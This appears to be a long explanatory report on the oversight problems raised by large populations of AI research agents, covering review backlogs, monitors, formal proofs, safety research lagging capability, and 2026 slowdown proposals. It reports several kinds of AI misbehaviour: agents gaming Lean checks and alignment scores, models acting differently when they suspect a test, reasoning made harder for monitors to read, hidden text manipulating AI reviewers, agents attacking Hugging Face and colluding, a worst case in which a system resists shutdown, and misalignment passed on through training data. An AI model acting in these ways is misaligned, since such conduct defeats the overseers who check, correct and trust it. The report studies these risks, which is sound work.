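Even if AI agents write in plain English, they can produce more than people can read. Lermen compares 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens per second, with 1,000 people who read full time at 250 words per minute. The agents write nearly a trillion tokens a day and the people read about 100 million words, so the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If computing power keeps growing at its recent pace and the number of agents grows with it, the ratio reaches a million after four years.

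His speed is about 24 times that of the Navier–Stokes agents. At their 41 tokens per second, 10,000 agents would write about 27 billion words a day, and the 1,000 readers could read a third of one per cent of them.

The usual proposal is to have cheap AI monitors read everything and pass only the suspicious parts to people. Suppose a monitor divides a day's 27 billion words into 100 million passages, ten of which contain something seriously wrong. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless passage in every thousand. The 1,000 readers then have about 100,000 passages to read, a manageable volume that takes less than a third of their working time.

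However, each reader sees about 100 false alarms a day and a real problem about once every four months. Lermen points out that people who watch a reliable automatic process tend to stop checking it carefully, as researchers have documented for other kinds of automation. A monitor also depends on being able to read the agents' reasoning, and agents working on AI research could make that reasoning harder to read while looking for efficiency.

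### The review backlog

People can use a result without reading every draft behind it, but the results themselves pile up. Gusev and Bernal Neira would need months to review what their agents produced. They say they lack the time, and perhaps for some results the ability, to decide which to trust. Scientific publishing assumes that an author has checked the work and that reviewers then check it again. When agents produce more than their owner can check, some of the work doesn't get that first check.

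Other projects have run into the same problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a system that searched 51,000 papers for open problems and used automatic grading to select 77 results. Experts reviewed only 15, and one result later turned out to be already known. In another project, AI flagged 212 candidate solutions among 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 that graders assessed, 63 were correct and 13 meaningful, and most were rediscoveries.

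People who use AI as an assistant can still check its work and save time overall. In the survey of 637 scientists, nearly half of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time on checking, but someone who saves eight hours and spends three on checking is five hours ahead. This changes when the number of agents grows and the number of reviewers does not.

Suppose each agent finishes one result a week, a person needs 20 hours to check one, and a company has ten full-time reviewers. Together the reviewers can check 20 results a week, which is the output of 20 agents.

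| Agents | Share of results checked | Unchecked results after a year | Share checked if each takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | None | All |
| 100 | 20% | 4,160 | All |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50,960 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 518,960 | 4% |

With 100 agents, the ten reviewers would need another four years to clear a year's backlog. Better tools that cut review time to one hour per result would help a great deal, but they would only postpone the problem, because review time still grows in proportion to the number of agents. Checking everything from 10,000 agents would take 5,000 reviewers at 20 hours per result, or 250 at one hour.

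The table probably exaggerates the problem in fields that depend on experiments. If agents spend most of their time waiting for chips or cells, they produce fewer results, and reviewers have more time for each. The backlog should be worst in theoretical work, where thinking is the main input.

Builders of research agents could make checking easier but often do not. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83 per cent release their code. Only 38 per cent release the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38 per cent report a way of checking whether a result is new. Nine systems choose their next step based on their own results, and seven of these check the results only by running the code again. Only one had outside validation, and that system predates language-model agents. The sample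 is small, and two people classifying the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released code.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics has the best solution to the backlog. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is written as a program, and a small checker tests whether every step follows the rules of logic. A proof that passes and relies on no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong, so people don't have to trust the agent that wrote it or read its reasoning.

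The checker establishes that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but it cannot establish that this statement is the claim somebody meant to prove. Suppose a mathematician wants to show that every stable flow stays smooth, but the formal definition of "stable" accidentally excludes every flow. The statement is then true because it applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Something similar happened in a formalisation in kinetic theory, where one statement referred to a class of objects that contained only the zero function. A human reviewer caught the problem after Lean had accepted the statement.

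Agents also take shortcuts. In one group of research agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a trick in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, which exposes the placeholder but not a trick in a definition, because the trick changes what the statement means and leaves the logic intact. Agents that exploited the scoring system in Wen and colleagues' alignment experiment would presumably look for such tricks in Lean too.

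Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim, but this is far less work than checking the proof. OpenAI's report on the Navier–Stokes equations is 166 pages long. If Lean accepts a proof, a reviewer can leave the steps to the computer and compare the formal statement and its definitions with the official problem.

A proof that passes a formal check doesn't show whether the result is new, interesting or useful, and it may not help people understand why the result is true. Most AI research also has nothing to formalise. For example, someone has to try a training method on large models to find out whether it works better on them.

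### AI reviewers, samples and replication

Where no proof checker exists, AI reviewers should be compared with human review as it is actually practised, which is weaker than many people assume. In controlled trials, human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers planted in a manuscript. Large replication projects reproduced 36 per cent of the results they tested in psychology and 61 per cent in experimental economics.

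AI reviewers do some of the checking well. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Automatic checkers with access to the logs found nearly all the failed runs that researchers had planted, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Agents that reviewed student projects caught technical faults reliably but missed problems of interpretation. Most of these results come from older models, so current ones may do better.

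Adding more copies of the same reviewer catches few extra errors. A panel of nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that it was worth only about two independent votes. In the formula for correlated errors, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, which limits the panel to about 2.3 votes however many copies join it. If each independent reviewer catches 30 per cent of errors, nine would together catch 96 per cent and two would catch 51 per cent. Models also favour their own writing, and text hidden in a submission can manipulate them. Using models from different companies should help, and so should using reviewers with different records of past work.

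The pressure to use AI reviewers will grow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents alone will run some institutions wherever they are faster or cheaper. Lermen objects that people would need to know an AI overseer is reliable, and that establishing this is itself a task for alignment research, which is harder to score and verify than capabilities research.

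People can stay involved by checking a random sample of the results. If reviewers check 300 and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all the results are wrong. The sample size needed is almost the same whether the agents produced 10,000 results or a million. At 20 hours per result, the ten reviewers would need 15 weeks to check 300.

That calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 30 per cent, a clean sample of 300 rules out an error rate above about 3.3 per cent, so more than 300 of 10,000 results could still be wrong. Sampling also measures how common errors are without finding most of them. If an agent has deliberately sabotaged one result in 10,000, there is a 3 per cent chance that the sample includes it. That may be acceptable for routine mistakes in routine work, but it is little protection against a rare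 error with severe consequences.

Replication needs less human reading. A second group of agents can repeat an experiment from the written description and compare the numbers, which catches bugs and lucky results. Replication works best when the second group uses a different model and doesn't see the first group's code, since copies of one model may make the same mistake. A failed replication still leaves a question for people to settle, as it did in Research City.

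Repeating every experiment once would use half of a company's computing power for experiments, halving the number of new ones it could run. If experiments limit AI research, that would slow progress by up to half. A company racing its competitors would probably replicate only the results it was about to build on.

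## What could such a population destabilise?

Companies racing one another already have a reason to skip checks, and faster researchers would strengthen it. A large population of AI researchers could also concentrate power in a few companies, disrupt how science trains people and gives credit, and pass errors from agent to agent. Sceptics doubt that any of this would happen quickly, because institutions take decades to absorb a new technology.

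### Safety work that falls behind

Agents improve fastest at work that software can score. Lermen argues that this gives capability research, which makes models more able, an advantage over alignment research. An agent trying to improve a model's programming can test every change on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The best model solved about 20 per cent of the repairs when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several models solved more than 85 per cent by early 2026.

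Nobody has a comparable score for honesty, or for whether a model would let people correct it. Tests exist, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research found that, in up to a third of cases, one version of Claude remarked unprompted that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Some alignment questions have no agreed answer to test against, such as what a model should do in an emergency when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

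An invented example shows how safety work could fall behind capability work. A company takes 12 months to develop each generation of models, and its safety team takes 12 months to work out how to make that generation safe. AI then makes capability work twice as fast and safety work 1.3 times as fast. Over two years the company develops four generations, and the safety team finishes its work on 2.6 of them. To keep up, the team would have to work about 1.5 times as fast as that. If λ, the return to extra effort, is 0.5, this would take about 2.4 times as much effort.

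In Lermen's worst case, the company ends up with a misaligned system so much more capable than people that it can resist retraining, shutdown or replacement by an older version. Alignment would have to fail both badly and late for this to happen, and he argues only that it could.

AI researchers might speed up safety work too. In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing power. The best evidence for this hope is an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which nine agents far outscored two people on an alignment problem. But that problem had a numerical score, which the agents also learned to game. AI can evidently speed up alignment research once someone has found a way to score the results, but Lermen argues that people often can't find one.

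Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a different reason for hope: safety researchers now have models worth studying. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act by themselves, so he compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two with models like today's could greatly reduce the risk, but capability work would have to slow down to provide that time.

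### A lead that outsiders cannot see

The companies with the most chips can run the largest populations of AI researchers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government and universities. Companies already use new models for their own research before releasing them. If that research speeds up, the models inside a company get further ahead of those the public can use. Outsiders then have less chance to notice dangers and less power to act on them.

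The participants agreed that AI research might accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started operating outside the company. They disagreed widely about how likely this was and doubted that new data would resolve this, because those who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau had different assumptions about how AI research works.

Some of this secrecy already exists. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents ran on an unreleased model, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about its pace. Amodei has listed AI companies themselves among the dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that they control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day.

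A careless slowdown could widen the gap in access to AI between companies and the public. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The companies' own researchers would then keep getting better tools while everyone else waited for them.

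The usual reply is that no company can keep a lead because rivals catch up within months, as the near-tie between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggests. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that anyone with access to current models can run research agents, so no single company or institution can control how fast their use spreads.

But a lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If companies advance at twice the old pace, one that is six months behind is missing what used to be a year of progress. At ten times the old pace, it is missing five years. Rivals also catch up partly by studying released models and published methods, and the leading company can withhold both.

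Toner and colleagues expect that close competition will also push companies to automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". If rivals do follow within months, that makes a monopoly less likely but a race more likely.

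Governments face the same pressure. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, President Trump said the contest with China would have "a winner and a loser", and probably no second place. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that even Amodei wants a slowdown only if China cannot use it to overtake the United States, and that he supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

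### Science that assumes slow results

Universities judge researchers largely by their publications, which works as long as each one takes a lot of skilled human effort. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask what a publication count means when the human contribution is a prompt. They also ask why a university would pay a researcher instead of buying computing time, and whether the best researcher will be the one with the largest computing budget.

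Mathematicians have argued about this the most. In June 2026 a group of them published the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Harris, who co-wrote it, complains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that publicity from AI companies distorts the image of a field whose main goal is to expand human understanding. According to UC San Diego Today, universities are short of money and the technology industry offers attractive work, so researchers may come to favour questions that suit automated methods over more important ones.

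On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a sharper warning. They had discussed it for only a week and thought the matter too urgent for wider consultation, according to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report. The signatories won their medals between 1978 and 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, and include Terence Tao, who posted the text on his blog.

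The signatories argue that solving a famous problem matters because it usually takes a new idea. Other mathematicians then explain and simplify the idea until students can learn it, which can take decades. A solved problem is therefore a sign that understanding has grown. AI companies use solved problems as a benchmark, which rewards them for producing solutions quickly whether or not anyone understands more. The signatories fear that mass-produced true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

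Teachers set problems for a similar reason. They already know the answers, but want students to develop the skills that research requires. The signatories also object that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work. Understanding AI warns that if a company might spend millions of dollars to finish a project it has heard about, mathematicians, who now share ideas early, will have to keep promising work secret until it is ready to publish.

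It is too soon to measure any of these losses. Mathematicians soon simplified Claude's proof about the zeta function, which is mildly reassuring, but that result concerned one of the most famous problems in mathematics. There might be nobody willing to simplify the proofs of a thousand routine theorems.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also worry about rushed results, but they don't think aiming AI at famous problems is harmful in itself. Anyone with access to the models can do it, so they would rather institutions adapted. They think universities and journals should decide now how to respond if AI review becomes as reliable as expert review, or if agents overtake people in a whole field. The Fields medallists also accept that their profession "will need to adapt". OpenAI has announced an independent advisory group of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group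 will help coordinate the release of the OpenAI model's solutions to more than 100 further open problems.

A journal could change its rules within months, for example by requiring a computer-checked proof with every AI-written theorem. Changing how researchers are trained is harder. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a curriculum designed around today's models will take effect only after newer models have replaced them. A student who starts a five-year doctorate now has to choose skills that will be useful in 2031.

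### A population that changes itself

Shared memory spreads mistakes as fast as discoveries. Suppose 20 agents read each false note before anyone corrects it, and one in ten of them builds on it and repeats the claim in a new note. Each false note then leads to two more, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024. If a reviewer corrects each note after eight agents have read it, each leads to 0.8 more on average, and the error dies out after a total of about five notes. A note could reach 20 fast agents in minutes, so the reviewer would usually have to be another agent.

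Traits can also spread through training data in which people can see no sign of them. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it write thousands of sequences of numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything else, then trained another copy of the model on the rest. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time, and the newly trained copy more than 60 per cent of the time. They called the effect subliminal learning. A copy trained on numbers from a misaligned model also picked up bad behaviour, giving misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

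The effect largely depends on the two models having started from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. Training the student to imitate the teacher moves its weights by a small multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is a positive multiple of the squared length of JΔ, so it is never negative. A small training step therefore never takes the student away from the teacher's trait, and usually takes it closer, whatever the text is about. If the models started from different weights, Δ is a change to weights the student never had, and the guarantee no longer holds.

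Training also mattered, because copies that only read the number sequences in their context did not pick up the trait. Agents that exchange notes should therefore be less exposed to this effect than agents that are trained on one another's outputs. A company that trains its next model on its agents' combined records would meet both conditions if the models share a starting point. Later in 2025, however, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, were usually enough to suppress the effect.

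A population can also organise itself in ways nobody planned. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had begun working together without being told to. Asaria and colleagues infer that any large population will organise itself whether or not its designers help, but one incident is weak evidence for a general rule.

They therefore want designers to build institutions for agents in advance, with rules that the software enforces. In simulated markets they cite, enforced rules cut severe collusion among agents from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs, while telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. They also prefer to give an agent a broad purpose, such as advancing its field, because an agent with a fixed target tends to sacrifice whatever the target leaves out. In one test, they asked a group of agents for hand-checkable proofs of tighter bounds on the Ramsey number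 R(5,5), the smallest party size that guarantees five mutual acquaintances or five mutual strangers. The group reported that it had found no such proof rather than inventing one.

Even an enforced ban on messages between agents does not guarantee that they will act independently. Asaria and colleagues also cite pricing agents that communicated only through their prices and still charged more than a competitive market would allow.

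### The case that institutions slow everything down

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster AI research mainly shortens the invention that comes before them.

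Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned their buildings and workflow to suit them. Organisations also have good reason to adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases. Even tools that are easy to use can have a small effect at first. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

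Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI's dangers. A capable system has little power unless people give it some, and they can limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as engineers do with other hazardous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to make up a growing part of people's jobs. They doubt that competition always punishes caution, since Waymo did better in self-driving cars than Cruise, which had a worse safety record. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few trusted companies because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also argue that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, so more papers need not mean more progress.

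Much of the evidence from 2026 fits their view. OpenAI's agents complete much shorter tasks inside the company than benchmarks suggest. Even if drug discovery were instant, trials and review would still take a decade. Understanding AI quotes Tao's judgement that settling the Navier–Stokes question would not radically change weather forecasting, because fluid simulations already work well. METR's November report on Anthropic, quoted by ETV Bharat, found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life".

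The view fits AI companies less well. They build the tools, adopt them before release and rearrange their work around them, so the stages that take decades elsewhere can take weeks. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Agents can also cause harm before they are adopted, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face were part of another company's test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the attack was a failure of ordinary containment, which they want companies to improve.

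Their argument also implies that if institutions are slow to adopt AI, they will probably be slow to regulate it and to prepare for its mistakes. This is a small problem if AI's abilities also grow gradually inside the companies, but a large one if they don't.

### Slowing down on purpose

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. AI had sped up progress drastically since about the summer by helping to build its successors, he wrote, and the July attack had shown how a misaligned group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

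1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

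Training would continue under this plan, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it.

Other company heads quickly supported him. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed the plan (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). Hassabis had already proposed an industry body that would test models before release (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of automated AI development.

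The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, and both governments that would matter most objected. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Alberto also mentions the suspicion that the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Even companies willing to slow down may break antitrust law if they agree with competitors to hold back their products. Altman argued that companies could start without waiting for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI had paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and in mid-September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold.

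On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no commitment to slow anything down. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

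Outside evaluators have made more progress. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which makes the evaluators less independent than they might appear.

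In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) asked for laws that require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slow the leading companies' progress more generally. He still considers a pause undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

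In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of these proposals but doubts that they would be strict enough. He argues that a company could write a risk report that meets the rules without revealing much, and that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, mainly to protect their trade secrets. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it.
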